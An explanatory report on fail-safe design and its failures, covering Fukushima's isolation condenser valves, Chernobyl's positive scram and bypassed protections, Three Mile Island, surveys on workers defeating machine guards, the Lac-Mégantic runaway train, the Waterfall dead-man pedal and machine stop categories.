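The pipes carried reactor steam out of the containment, so a break could have drained the reactor and released radioactive steam. To detect a break, sensors at a bend in each pipe measured a pressure difference that grows with the flow. If the flow was high enough to suggest a break, a circuit interrupted a steady current, and motors closed all four valves. The circuit was de-energize-to-trip, so losing its power had the same effect as detecting a break.

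Unlike a falling control rod, these valves needed power to reach their safe position. A loss of power in one circuit could trigger the signal to close, but the valve motors needed their own power supply to last long enough to move the valves.

### From the earthquake to the blackout

The earthquake struck at 14:46. The reactor scrammed, the grid connection failed and the diesel generators started. Both condensers started automatically at 14:52, and operators stopped them at 15:03.

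The *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012) by TEPCO, which owned the plant, says the operators did this to keep the coolant from cooling by more than 55°C an hour. Several operators told a commission set up by the Diet, Japan's parliament, that they were checking for a leak because the pressure was falling so fast. Japan's nuclear regulator could not settle the question because the Diet's library refused to release the interview records.

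The operators then controlled the pressure with condenser A alone, opening and closing valve 3A three times. They closed it for the last time at 15:34. The second tsunami wave arrived a minute later, and by 15:37 the unit had lost all AC power. DC power failed at almost the same time.

Condenser A was therefore already off when the flood came. The pipe-break protection closed a second valve on each condenser, although neither was cooling the reactor at the time. Without DC power, the operators could not reopen any of these valves from the control room.

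### Why nobody knew which valves were open

The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014) reconstructs the valve positions from a data recorder and site inspections. In the recorder's last entry, at 15:36:59, valves 2A and 2B were still open. Both later turned out to be closed, although no operator had closed them.

The detection circuits and the valve motors got their DC power from separate panels in the same basement, which flooded. The relays that carried the closing signal got theirs from a panel on the floor above, which stayed dry. If water reached the detection panel first, the signal would have gone out while the motors still had power. The valves outside the containment needed at most 15 seconds to close. If the motor panel had failed first, they would have stayed open.

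| Valves | Power | Position at 15:36:59 | Position after the blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2A, 2B | DC | Open | Closed |
| 3A, 3B | DC | Closed by operators | Closed |
| 1B, 4B | AC, already lost | Open | Very probably open |
| 1A, 4A | AC, still available | Open | Unknown |

Valves 1A and 4A could have ended up anywhere between open and closed, depending on whether AC or DC power failed first. TEPCO calls the order of the failures "a coincidental element".

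### What the operators believed and did

The control room's indicator lamps had gone out, so the operators could not see the valve positions. At 16:44, staff from the plant's emergency centre saw steam coming from the condenser vent. This was weak evidence that the condenser was working, because the water in tank A had reached about 100°C before the blackout and may have kept steaming even if the condenser had stopped. Operators set out at 17:19 to read the gauges in the reactor building but turned back because of unexpected radiation at the entrance.

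Some DC power returned at about 18:18, and lamps showed that valves 2A and 3A were closed. Valve 2A was normally open, so the operators correctly guessed that the power failure had set off the pipe-break signal. They opened both valves, hoping that the two valves inside the containment were open too. Steam appeared, then stopped. The operators suspected that the inner valves had closed, and worried that the tank had run out of water. They closed 3A at 18:25 and reopened it at 21:30, after starting a diesel fire pump that could refill the tank.

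Staff at the emergency centre still believed that the condenser was working. They had received reports of steam, and at 21:19 a gauge showed water above the top of the fuel. The reading was wrong. TEPCO later calculated that the water had fallen below the bottom of the fuel by about 19:40.

### What the loss of cooling cost

TEPCO calculated that the top of the fuel was exposed from about 18:10 and core damage began at about 18:50. Another Japanese analysis, cited by the Nuclear Regulation Authority, puts the start of damage at about 18:00. Either way, the operators' first attempt to restart the condenser came very late. TEPCO also modelled the condenser working for a time after each reopening, and found that this would have delayed the damage but not prevented it.

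If a condenser had been running from 15:37, the water in its tank could have lasted until roughly midnight, and by 20:50 the operators had a way to refill it. Instead, the core overheated and produced hydrogen, which exploded in the reactor building at 15:36 the next day. TEPCO says confusion over the condenser probably did not delay other emergency measures, though the company was judging its own response.

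### Where the investigations differ

The government's Investigation Committee concluded from plant records, logbooks and interviews that valves 1A and 4A were only slightly open, so too little steam reached the condenser. The Diet commission instead blamed hydrogen from the damaged core, which could have blocked the tubes. This is plausible because gas in the steam also disabled the condenser in BARC's simulation.

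The commission also rejected the idea that AC power could have outlasted DC power, because AC power charges the batteries. The Nuclear Regulation Authority disagreed because flooding could disable a DC panel even if the charger still worked. The authority considered the government's explanation possible but unproven, and did not rule out hydrogen.

Tank A's water level had fallen from about 80% to 65% by October 2011. TEPCO took this as a sign that the inner valves were at least partly open and had let some steam through. But tank B's gauge had risen to 85% without anyone adding water, so the gauges may be unreliable. The Science Council of Japan (2017) estimated that the valves were almost completely closed and that the condenser did not work after the blackout.

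### One valve with two safe states

Closing these valves is fail-safe when a pipe has broken, but they need to be open when the reactor has lost its other cooling. The book *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter* describes the automatic closure as "fail-dangerous" in the conditions at Unit 1.

The valve layout made isolation more reliable than cooling. Suppose each valve independently has a 1% chance of sticking in the wrong position. With two valves in a row on a pipe, isolation fails only if both stick open, a chance of 1 in 10,000. But cooling requires all four valves to be open, so the chance that at least one blocks it is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%. A second condenser helps only if the same flood doesn't disable both.

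Designers could instead require a powered signal to close the valves, but the valves would then stay open if a pipe broke during a blackout. Another option is to put the cooling equipment inside the containment, where a broken pipe would not release steam directly to the outside. The AP1000's passive heat exchanger is located there, and its outlet valves open when they lose air pressure, the opposite of the choice made at Unit 1.

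TEPCO concluded that the isolation logic needed improvement, and that procedures and training should cover how emergency equipment behaves when AC or DC power fails. It also noted that most plants with isolation condensers used the same arrangement. In 2012 the NRC ordered US plants to prepare for a long loss of AC power. That order was broader and left open which way such valves should fail.

### Relief valves and containment vents

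A spring mechanism opened Unit 1's relief valves at about 7.7 megapascals (MPa) without any power. Operators could also open them at lower pressures, but only with DC power and compressed air.

After the blackout, the valve springs probably kept the reactor from bursting. But each time the valves opened, they let out steam, which used up water, and the pressure stayed near 7 MPa, too high for the diesel fire pump to push water in. To use that pump, the operators needed the valves held open. The reactor pressure later dropped below 1 MPa, probably because of a leak, and a fire engine began supplying water at about 04:00.

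The containment presented a similar conflict. Closed valves keep radioactive material inside, but they also trap pressure, which at 23:50 was 600 kilopascals, above the maximum operating pressure of 528 kilopascals. The site superintendent ordered preparations for venting at 00:06, but the pressure did not fall until about 14:30. Workers waited for nearby residents to evacuate, then opened one vent valve by hand. Radiation kept them away from another, which needed compressed air, so they had to find and connect a temporary compressor.

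### Chernobyl: a scram that first added reactivity

At Chernobyl, the control rods' final position would have been safe, but moving them there from the fully withdrawn position could briefly raise the reactivity.

In the plant's RBMK reactors, steam raised reactivity instead of lowering it. The European Nuclear Society calls this a positive void coefficient. More power made more steam, which raised the power further.

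The control rods had a length of graphite, called a displacer, hanging below the absorbing section. When the absorber was out of the core, the displacer kept neutron-absorbing water out of much of the channel. But when the rod was fully withdrawn, some water remained below the displacer. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity there rose until the absorber arrived.

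INSAG-7, a 1992 report from the IAEA's nuclear safety advisory group, calls this a "positive scram". It says the rods took 18 seconds to insert fully because they had to push through water in narrow channels. The core was 7 metres high, so their average speed was about 0.4 metres per second.

On 26 April 1986, the staff at Chernobyl were testing whether a turbine could power some of the coolant pumps as it slowed down. Xenon had built up in the core, and the operators had withdrawn many control rods to compensate. The World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* says the remaining margin was equivalent to eight rods, when the required minimum was 15. The operators may not have known this, since the computer took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the margin. INSAG-7 says they thought the minimum was there to help them control how power was distributed in the core. They did not know that the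 void coefficient became more positive as the margin shrank.

The xenon was concentrated in the middle of the core, so the chain reactions above and below it were almost independent. The rods could therefore make the lower part supercritical while they absorbed neutrons at the top.

An operator pressed the scram button at 01:23:40. According to Nuclear Engineering International, alarms for a rapid rise in power followed three seconds later. At their average speed, the rods would have moved about 1.2 metres by then. The operating log recorded severe shocks and the rods stopping before they reached the bottom.

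Experts have disagreed about what started the runaway. *Reactivity calculations of the Chernobyl accident* attributes it mainly to a pressure drop at the reactor inlet and the positive void coefficient. *Time-independent neutronic analysis of the Chernobyl accident* calculates how much reactivity both the steam and the rods could have added. INSAG-7 also attributes the runaway at least partly to the slowing pumps. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, disputed the pumps' role in Nuclear Engineering International, pointing out that the flow had fallen by only 10% in 36 seconds. He had supervised the test, so he had a personal stake in the answer.

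INSAG-7 concludes that the scram "may well have been the decisive contributory factor", but that other design faults could have caused much the same accident. It also withdraws the advisory group's earlier claim that the reactor would have been saved if the operators had not blocked a trip.

Engineers had discovered the positive scram at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The chief design engineer told the other RBMK plants about it and promised changes, but did not make them. Many people apparently assumed that the conditions necessary for a positive scram would never occur.

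After the accident, engineers changed the rods' uppermost position so that they no longer started fully withdrawn. They also had to reduce the void coefficient. *Post-Chernobyl changes* (Bastien, 2000) gives using less graphite as one way to do this, but the plants instead added fixed absorbers and used more highly enriched fuel.

| Equipment | Usual safe state | When that state is wrong | Conflict? |
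|---|---|---|---|
| Control rods | Fully inserted | Never for stopping fission, but the first part of the stroke added reactivity at Chernobyl | Only on the way in |
| Containment valves | Closed, to hold in radioactive material | When the containment needs venting | Yes |
| Isolation condenser valves | Closed if a pipe breaks | When the reactor has no other cooling | Yes |
| Relief valves | Closed, to keep water in the reactor | When the pressure is too high for the vessel or for the available pumps | Yes |

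## Why do people disable automatic protections?

In the hours before the explosion at Chernobyl, the operators switched off or altered several automatic protections, mostly with permission, to keep them from interrupting a test. Elsewhere, people bypass protections informally to keep a machine producing. Sometimes they also misread what the plant is doing and override a protection that is working correctly.

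An authorized bypass can be safe. The Babcock & Wilcox key switch described earlier leaves three channels working, and EBR-II's staff added a special scram to replace the ones they bypassed. Chernobyl's staff had approval for much of what they did, but nobody had properly analysed how their test could affect the reactor.

### Chernobyl: how the verdict changed

Operators at Chernobyl could disable some safety systems and trips by connecting jumper wires to accessible terminals, and the plant's procedures sometimes allowed this, according to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992). That report revised the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-1, 1986), which relied on what Soviet experts had said at a meeting in Vienna. Those experts had not mentioned that a scram could add reactivity.

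| Protection | What the operators did | Their reason | Verdict in 1986 | Verdict in 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency core cooling | Closed its valves about 11 hours before the accident | To prevent a needless start during the test | Little effect, but a sign of careless attitudes | Chief engineer had approved it; no effect on the accident |
| Trip on low water level in the steam drums | Left it at the lower of two settings | To keep fluctuations from stopping the test, by the 1986 account | Serious violation | Still active at the lower setting; no effect |
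| Trip when both turbines stop | Switched it off about 40 minutes before the accident | To be able to repeat the test | Crucial violation; the trip would have saved the reactor | Procedures required this at low power; the trip might have destroyed the reactor sooner |

The assessment of disabling the turbine trip changed most. The trip would have inserted the same control rods that probably helped destroy the reactor when an operator pressed the scram button. Nuclear Engineering International estimates that disabling it only delayed the accident by 39 seconds.

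The emergency cooling would not have started even if the staff had left it on. A Soviet state commission, whose findings the IAEA published with its 1992 report, found no record of any signal to start it before or during the accident. But after the grid controller asked the staff to delay the shutdown, they ran the reactor at half power for hours with the emergency cooling off. The IAEA's advisers thought the disabling of protections had been treated "rather lightly", both by the operators and in the written procedures.

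The 1992 verdict on the water-level trip is less convincing. According to the Soviet commission, the water level fell below the higher trip setting when the reactor's power dropped unexpectedly, nearly an hour before the explosion. If the operators had selected that setting, as the rules required, the reactor would apparently have scrammed then. It is hard to say whether that scram would have been harmless, because that depends on where the rods were and how the power was distributed at the time.

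The most important limit that the operators broke, the minimum margin of 15 rods, had no automatic trip. Under the rules, the operators had to notice a breach and shut the reactor down themselves. The commission found that they had also run the reactor at or below this limit for more than six hours the previous day. Representatives of the reactor's scientific managers later conceded that plant safety "cannot be based on instructions".

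### Three Mile Island: turning down a system that was working

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve on the pressurizer at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania stuck open, and coolant escaped through it for more than two hours. A control room light seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it indicated only that the signal to close had been sent.

The falling pressure automatically started the high-pressure injection pumps, which supplied about 1,000 US gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute. The operators then cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. They thought the reactor had too much water because the water level in the pressurizer was rising. The pressurizer normally contains a cushion of steam that absorbs changes in pressure, and they had been trained never to let it fill with water.

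The level reading was probably correct, but it didn't show how much water was in the rest of the system. As the pressure fell, steam formed elsewhere and pushed water up towards the open valve. The operators should have realized from the low pressure that the reactor was losing coolant. They also had to deal with more than 100 alarms, and the printer that recorded them fell more than two hours behind.

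Investigators concluded that leaving the pumps at full injection would have prevented the core damage, even with the valve stuck open. Instead, much of the core was uncovered for long periods, and the cladding failed on about 90% of the fuel rods.

The operators' mistake was also predictable. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, another Babcock & Wilcox plant, and operators reduced the injection for the same reason. That reactor was at only 9% power, and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer warned internally that the same event at full power could uncover the core, but nobody passed clear instructions to other plants before the accident. The training simulator also could not reproduce these conditions.

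### How often workers defeat machine guards

Factories provide more data on deliberate bypassing than reactors do. Many machines have an interlock, a switch that stops the machine when someone opens a guard. Workers can bypass it by taping it down or inserting a spare key.

Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues collected 940 questionnaires, mainly about metalworking firms, for Germany's industrial accident insurers (*Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, 2006). About 65% came from inspectors and safety specialists. The respondents estimated that workers had permanently or temporarily defeated about 37% of protective devices. When asked for reasons, 22% cited saving time or working faster, 14% cited time or performance pressure, and 7% cited higher output. They thought about a third of firms tolerated the practice.

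The team also examined 202 machines with defeated protections. Of these, 58% dated from 1995 or later, so old equipment was not the main explanation.

A newer survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, covers 2020 to 2022 and all industries. DGUV is the umbrella organization of Germany's accident insurers. Its 839 respondents, mostly safety professionals, estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines. The bypass was temporary on 17.2% and permanent on 10%. The respondents could name several tasks that most often led to it:

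| Task | Share of respondents who named it |
|---|---|
| Finding and clearing faults | 63.3% |
| Setup and adjustment | 52.1% |
| Repair | 51.1% |

These figures don't show that the problem has shrunk since 2006, since the older study counted protective devices and the newer one counted machines. In wood and metal firms, the closest match to the 2006 sample, the newer estimate was 39.6%. Still, 57.3% of respondents believed the problem had shrunk over the previous ten years.

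Both surveys also rely on people's estimates instead of inspections, and DGUV recruited some of its respondents through social media and trade fairs. In a separate publication, DGUV calls the 2006 study the only systematic investigation so far, so there is little evidence on such a common practice.

Managers often know that safeguards are being defeated. Just over half of the respondents in the newer survey knew of a case in which a superior was aware of it. Where managers tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. The accident rate was also about twice as high (36.8% compared with 17.9%). Tolerance may well cause some of this difference, but respondents who know a firm's shop floor well are also more likely to have heard about both the tolerance and the accidents.

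### Why needless stops lead to bypassing

Suppose a worker has to stop a machine 20 times a shift to clear jams, and each stop takes two minutes longer than reaching in while it runs. Disabling the interlock saves 40 minutes a shift. If reaching in causes one injury in 5,000 shifts, the worker can expect to go about 20 years without being hurt. But a factory with 100 such machines, each running one shift a day, can expect an injury every ten weeks.

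These numbers are invented, but they may help explain a finding in DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021). Most people working at machines with bypassed protections know about the bypass, but few feel at greater risk. Experts nevertheless attribute just over a quarter of machine accidents to bypassed protections.

Workers also seem less likely to disable protections that don't get in their way. In the newer survey, 45.4% of respondents said workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards. 14.9% said this about devices such as light barriers, which DGUV says people generally find less of a hindrance.

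False trips create the same incentive, and they also make people distrust the protection. Suppose a real hazard occurs once in ten years and a false trip occurs once a month. Of the 121 trips, 120 are false, so an operator who assumes that a trip is false will almost always be right. With the invented numbers used earlier for reactor channels, two-out-of-four voting reduces false trips by a factor of about 65, to about two in ten years. Roughly one trip in three is then real.

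The surveys did not measure false trips separately, but a choice by Chernobyl's designers shows the same pressure. The water level in the steam drums normally fell during a rapid automatic power reduction, so if the trip had switched to its higher setting automatically, it would have shut the reactor down completely each time. The designers therefore left the switching to the operators. The Soviet commission thought equipment could have solved the problem and criticized the designers for putting continued operation first.

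### Which remedies match the motive?

Requiring a key to bypass a protection works best against operators who improvise. After the Chernobyl accident, plants with the same type of reactor introduced a two-key system for bypassing the emergency protection and a rule against bypassing it while the reactor is at power, according to the IAEA. But a key doesn't help if the person in charge of it approves the bypass. Chernobyl's chief engineer had authorized isolating the emergency cooling, and a second key would probably not have stopped him.

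A time limit deals with bypasses that outlast their purpose, such as the isolated cooling system at Chernobyl or the permanent bypasses on 10% of machines in the DGUV survey. Permanent bypasses are especially dangerous because other workers may not know about them. When the time runs out, the machine should stop and not restart, since someone may still be inside it.

An automatic indicator can warn those workers too, but it has to measure the actual state of the equipment. The light at Three Mile Island showed only the command sent to the valve, and a bypass light wired to a key switch would not show a bypass made with a jumper wire behind the panel.

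Designers can also make interlocks harder to defeat. The European standard in force when Apfeld and colleagues wrote required interlocks that nobody could defeat by hand or with a readily available object, such as a screw or a coin. Its successor, ISO 14119, directs designers to look for and, where possible, remove reasons workers might want to defeat an interlock. It also covers coded interlocks, which respond only to a matching key-like part, so a piece of metal or an ordinary magnet won't trigger them.

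A spare coded part can still defeat the safeguard, however. Some respondents told DGUV that manufacturers had delivered machines with substitute parts for this purpose, and 21.3% had seen a manufacturer's staff defeat a safeguard.

The most promising approach is probably to remove people's reason for bypassing protections. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) attributes much of the problem to machines that have no safe way to do setup or troubleshooting. A designer could add a mode in which the machine runs slowly with the guard open, and only while the worker holds down a button. This replaces an informal bypass with an authorized one that has its own protection, as EBR-II had with its special scram.

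Nobody seems to have measured how well these remedies work. The DGUV respondents most often recommended "intelligent" safeguards, such as cameras that can tell people from machinery (72.4%), followed by a clear commitment from management (66.9%) and safeguards that are harder to defeat (53.5%).

Most of these measures would not have helped at Three Mile Island, where the operators used an ordinary control and thought they were protecting the plant. Better training and a direct measurement of the water in the reactor would have addressed their mistake. Designers could also prevent operators from reducing the injection until instruments confirm that the core has enough water. But a protection that nobody can override is dangerous when it is wrong. At Browns Ferry, operators had to bypass a trip before they could drain the pipes and insert the remaining rods. At Fukushima, operators needed to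 reopen valves that a protection had closed.

### What a control room cannot bypass

Several of the protections described earlier have no switch in the control room. Operators there can't turn off Doppler feedback, pull a rod past a mechanical stop or keep a hot Curie-point latch from releasing its rod. They also can't hold up a pressurized water reactor's rods once the trip breakers are open, although workers can bypass parts of the logic that opens those breakers. People with tools and access can also defeat mechanical protections, for example by removing a stop or jamming a latch.

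Operators may have some control even over reactivity feedback. The operators at Chernobyl withdrew control rods, unaware that this strengthened the positive feedback from steam until it outweighed the negative feedback from the hot fuel. The first fuel load included fixed absorbers that limited the steam effect, but the designers allowed plants to remove them as the fuel burned. After the accident, engineers added fixed absorbers that the control system cannot move.

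## How do trains, robots and machines stop when control is lost?

About 70 years before the first reactor ran, railways had a brake that applied itself when something broke. Air pressure holds the brake off, much as electricity holds some control rods up. Factory machines use the same idea. But a moving train or machine also has to stop before it is safe, and on a slope something then has to hold it in place.

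### Air brakes that apply when the pressure falls

The American inventor George Westinghouse patented his first air brake in 1869. It was a "straight" air brake, which needs pressure to stop the train. A compressor on the locomotive filled a tank with air, and the driver braked by sending that air through a pipe to a cylinder under each car, which pushed the brake shoes against the wheels. If a hose burst or the train came apart, the cars had no brakes.

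Westinghouse's automatic brake of 1872 reversed this. The pipe stays full of air while the train runs, and a fall in pressure applies the brakes. Each car carries its own reservoir of compressed air and a "triple valve", which has a piston with air from the pipe on one side and air from the reservoir on the other. The valve has three jobs:

1. **Charging and releasing.** When the pressure is higher in the pipe, the piston uncovers a small groove through which air from the pipe fills the reservoir. The valve also lets the air out of the brake cylinder, so the brakes are off.
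2. **Applying.** When the driver lets air out of the pipe, or a hose breaks, the higher pressure in the reservoir pushes the piston the other way. This closes the groove and sends air from the reservoir into the brake cylinder.
3. **Holding.** The reservoir loses pressure as the cylinder fills. Once its pressure drops just below that of the pipe, the piston moves back far enough to cut off the supply, and the cylinder keeps the air it has.

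The third job lets the driver choose how hard to brake. On North American freight cars, the reservoir typically has about 2.5 times the volume of the cylinder, so each pound per square inch (psi) that the reservoir loses adds about 2.5 psi to the cylinder. Lowering the pipe from 90 to 80 psi therefore puts about 25 psi in the cylinder. The limit comes when the two pressures are equal:

90 − x = 2.5x, so x ≈ 26 psi

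Both are then at about 64 psi, and letting more air out of the pipe slowly adds no more braking.

If a train breaks in two, the brake pipe separates and both halves brake, including the one without a locomotive. But the brakes stay on only while air stays in the cylinders, and it leaks out past the seals.

### Lac-Mégantic: a leak too slow to apply the brakes

On the night of 5 July 2013, a locomotive engineer working alone parked an oil train with five locomotives and 72 loaded tank cars on a 0.92% slope at Nantes, Quebec. Two hours later, the train ran away and killed 47 people in the town of Lac-Mégantic, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Runaway and main-track derailment* (2014).

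The engineer stopped the train with the automatic brakes. He then applied the "independent" brakes, which act only on the locomotives. These are straight air brakes, so they need pressure to work. He also shut down four of the locomotives and set seven hand brakes, which press the shoes against the wheels without air. He then released the automatic brakes to test the hand brakes, but he left the independent brakes on, so the test did not show whether the hand brakes alone could hold the train.

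The remaining locomotive had an engine fault and caught fire shortly after he left. Firefighters put out the fire by cutting off the fuel, which stopped the engine and with it the last compressor. The air began to leak away at about 1 psi a minute. Holding the train took about 146,700 pounds of braking force (650 kilonewtons), and the investigators calculated what it had:

| | Hand brakes, pounds | Independent brakes, pounds | Total, pounds |
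|---|---|---|---|
| When parked | 48,600 | 215,500 | 264,100 |
| When it began to roll, about an hour after the engine stopped | 48,600 | 97,400 | 146,000 |

The train rolled 7.2 miles (11.6 kilometres) downhill, reached 65 mph (105 km/h) and derailed on a curve in the middle of the town. About 6 million litres of crude oil spilled and caught fire.

The automatic brakes did not come on as the pipe lost pressure, because the valves on the cars needed a fall of about 3 psi a minute to apply them. Designers build in a threshold like this because the pressure in a long pipe always fluctuates a little, and brakes that came on each time would be unusable. In a classic triple valve, the charging groove creates the threshold. If the pipe leaks slowly, air flows back out of the reservoir through the groove, and the pressures on the two sides of the piston stay nearly equal. In one test after the accident,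 investigators lowered the pressure in a car's pipe by 80 psi over 75 minutes, and the brakes never engaged.

The scram system at Browns Ferry had the same weakness to a slow loss of air, and the remedy was to add a scram triggered by low air pressure. Electronically controlled train brakes similarly apply on every car when pressure in the brake pipe drops below 50 psi, but this train had conventional brakes.

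Another protection failed because of its wiring. The lead locomotive had a device that brakes the train if the engineer stops responding. On many locomotives, cutting power to this device also applies the brakes, and the firefighters had switched off the electrical breakers. But a previous owner had wired the lead locomotive's device directly to the battery, so it never lost power. The investigators tested eight of the railway's locomotives, and on five, switching off the breakers did not apply the brakes. No rule required locomotives to brake when the breakers were off. If the brakes had applied automatically that night, they would probably have held the train until morning.

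This would only have been a temporary defence, because the air in the cars' cylinders leaks too. The investigators cite one earlier case in which it had leaked away after about seven hours, and another in which most of the cars had lost it after about one. The railway's own instructions prohibited crews from relying on air brakes to hold a parked train and required at least nine hand brakes on a train of this length. The investigators found that the engineer needed 18 to 26, depending on how hard he turned the brake wheels, or 15 to 20 if he set them while the automatic brakes were still on. In a trial on a similar train, shutting down the locomotives and setting 18 hand brakes took only eight minutes longer than shutting them down and setting seven.

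The same general problem had occurred before. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Insufficient Brakes Applied to Cars Placed in a Siding* describes coal cars that rolled away near Hanlon, Alberta, in January 2012. The crew had set one hand brake instead of the required two, and the cars moved when the air brakes lost pressure. At Nantes, crews had always left a locomotive running, so years of parking trains there had never tested whether the hand brakes alone were enough.

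Heavy road vehicles avoid this failure with spring brakes. Air pressure holds the brakes off, and when the air leaks out, quickly or slowly, the springs apply them and keep them on.

### Waterfall: a pedal that detected weight

Air brakes protect against a train that breaks apart, but not against a driver who collapses with the power on. A dead-man control is meant to stop the train in that case. The driver has to keep pressing a pedal or holding a handle, and letting go cuts the power and applies the emergency brakes.

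On 31 January 2003, a four-car passenger train left Waterfall station, south of Sydney, and kept accelerating. It overturned at about 117 km/h on a curve with a speed limit of 60 km/h. The train could be expected to overturn there at about 110 km/h. The driver and six of the 47 passengers died. According to Research Data Australia, a special commission found that the driver had suffered a sudden cardiac arrest and that the weight of his legs had kept the pedal down.

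The pedal had to stay in a middle position and was designed to stop the train if pressed too lightly or too hard. The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation* reports that the pedal worked correctly when tested after the crash. But when investigators measured it and five others of the same type, setting a pedal took 84 to 96 newtons, while holding it in place took only about 39 to 54.

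The investigators asked three police officers of the driver's height and weight, about 118 kilograms, to sit limply in a simulator, and then repeated some of the tests on a moving train. A person over 110 kilograms with both feet forward on the pedal could hold it without trying. The driver could have used either the pedal or a twist handle to keep the train running. A limp hand sometimes kept the handle in position too, though not reliably.

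The rail authority had known about the problem for 14 years. In November 1988 one of its instructors wrote that the weight of his legs would hold the pedal. The manufacturer first said it could not reproduce this, then accepted in 1991 that it was theoretically possible for a driver heavier than 115 kilograms. Its solicitors later argued that nobody can design such a pedal without limitations, and that the authority's specification had not asked for one. The argument has some merit. A stiffer pedal would detect more unconscious drivers, but drivers were already reporting strain injuries from the controls, and some wedged the pedal with a flagstick.

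The daily checks could not have revealed the fault, because they only confirmed that the pedal worked when someone pressed and released it, and did not test how it responded to an unconscious driver's legs. The authority also relied on the guard at the other end of the train to apply the brakes, but guards had no training in recognizing when a train was going too fast.

### What a vigilance control adds

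A vigilance control requires the driver to respond at intervals instead of pressing steadily, because an incapacitated driver's limp leg can hold down a pedal. If the driver does nothing for a set time, it shows a light, then sounds an alarm, and then brakes. Some versions also count ordinary driving actions as a response and shorten the wait at higher speeds.

Sydney's suburban trains had no vigilance control in 2003. The train reached a signal just before the curve about 68 seconds after the driver's last probable action. A study for the special commission concluded that the vigilance control fitted to some of the authority's intercity trains would have braked the train in time.

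The investigators still advised against treating a vigilance control as a full substitute for a dead-man control, because a train can reach a dangerous speed in less time than the shortest warning cycle. At 117 km/h, a train covers almost 2 kilometres in a minute. A vigilance control also confirms only that somebody responded, so a driver who acknowledges the alarm out of habit can still miss a speed limit. Preventing that requires equipment that compares the train's speed with the limit for the track.

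### Three ways to stop a machine

Industrial robots use a device similar to the Waterfall pedal. Someone programming a robot from inside its fence holds a three-position switch. The robot can move only while the switch is in the middle position, so it stops if the person lets go or clenches their hand in a panic.

The stop that follows can take different forms. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three:

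| Category | What happens | Power to the motors afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The machine loses power immediately, and friction or a mechanical brake stops it | Off |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to a stop under control, and then lose power | Off |
| 2 | The motors bring the machine to a stop under control, and then hold it there | On |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. Category 2 suits a routine pause because the machine can restart at once, but the motor still has power when someone walks up to the machine.

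Modern machines often cut power to the motor electronically, using a function called safe torque off, which is defined in the standard IEC 61800-5-2. An electric drive turns its motor by switching transistors on and off in a precise pattern. Safe torque off blocks the signals that control this switching, so the motor can't keep turning under power. In a typical drive, two separate circuits each need a steady voltage to keep the motor enabled, so a cut cable has the same effect as pressing the stop button. Even if the computer that plans the machine's movements commands full speed, the motor produces no torque.

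Safe torque off only stops the motor from producing torque, so a spinning saw blade keeps spinning and a raised load comes down. It also doesn't isolate the motor electrically, so an electrician can still get a shock from the terminals.

Stopping the movement and holding the load is a job for a brake. The usual kind has springs that clamp a disc and an electromagnet that pulls the clamp open, so the brake closes when the current stops. Most large robot arms have one at each joint. It takes a moment to close, and if that moment is a tenth of a second, a freely falling load drops about 5 centimetres first:

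drop = ½ × 9.81 × 0.1² ≈ 0.05 metres

Friction in the gears reduces this in practice. A worn or oily brake increases it or fails to hold the load at all. This weakness goes unnoticed while the motor holds the load, so some robots regularly test their brakes by closing them and pushing against them with the motor.

A locked arm can also be dangerous. If it has pinned someone against a fixture, cutting the power keeps them there, so rescuers need a way to release the brakes or move the arm by hand. Like the valves at Fukushima, the brakes default to a position that is safe in most emergencies but not all.

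### How far it travels before it stops

A machine keeps moving at full speed until the stop takes effect, and then it slows down:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

Suppose a driverless cart is moving at 2 metres a second, and 0.2 seconds pass between a sensor detecting a person and the cart starting to slow. It travels 0.4 metres in that time. If its motors then slow it at 4 metres per second squared, it needs another 2² / (2 × 4) = 0.5 metres, which makes 0.9 metres in total. With the same reaction time and invented but plausible decelerations, other stops compare as follows:

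| Type of stop | Starting speed | Deceleration | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 0, coasting without a brake | 2 m/s | 0.5 m/s² | 4.4 m |
| Category 0, with spring-applied brakes | 2 m/s | 2 m/s² | 1.4 m |
| Category 1, with the motors slowing the cart | 2 m/s | 4 m/s² | 0.9 m |
| Category 1, from a lower speed | 0.5 m/s | 4 m/s² | 0.13 m |

The person may be moving too. The cart in the 0.9-metre case takes 0.7 seconds to stop, and someone walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second covers 1.1 metres in that time, so the sensor would have to detect them at least 2 metres away.

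In this example the controlled stop is the shortest, but it relies on the drive working properly for another half second. If the drive has failed and holds the cart at 2 metres a second until a timer removes the power, the cart travels an extra metre before the spring-applied brakes begin to act, and 2.4 metres in all. A designer can reduce that distance by adding a separate circuit that checks whether the cart is slowing down and cuts the power as soon as it isn't. A Category 0 stop takes longer when the cart is working properly, but it doesn't depend on the drive.

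Reducing the speed shortens the stopping distance under every category. At a quarter of the speed, the cart stops in about a seventh of the distance. China's first national standards for humanoid robots, which take effect in April 2027, suggest a top speed of 0.5 metres a second near people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026).

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Unlike the machines described so far, a two-legged robot generally can't stand still without power, because it stays upright by constantly correcting its balance. The Chinese standards call for a robot to update its information about its own joints and posture at least 200 times a second, and to recalculate the movement of its whole body at least every 20 milliseconds.

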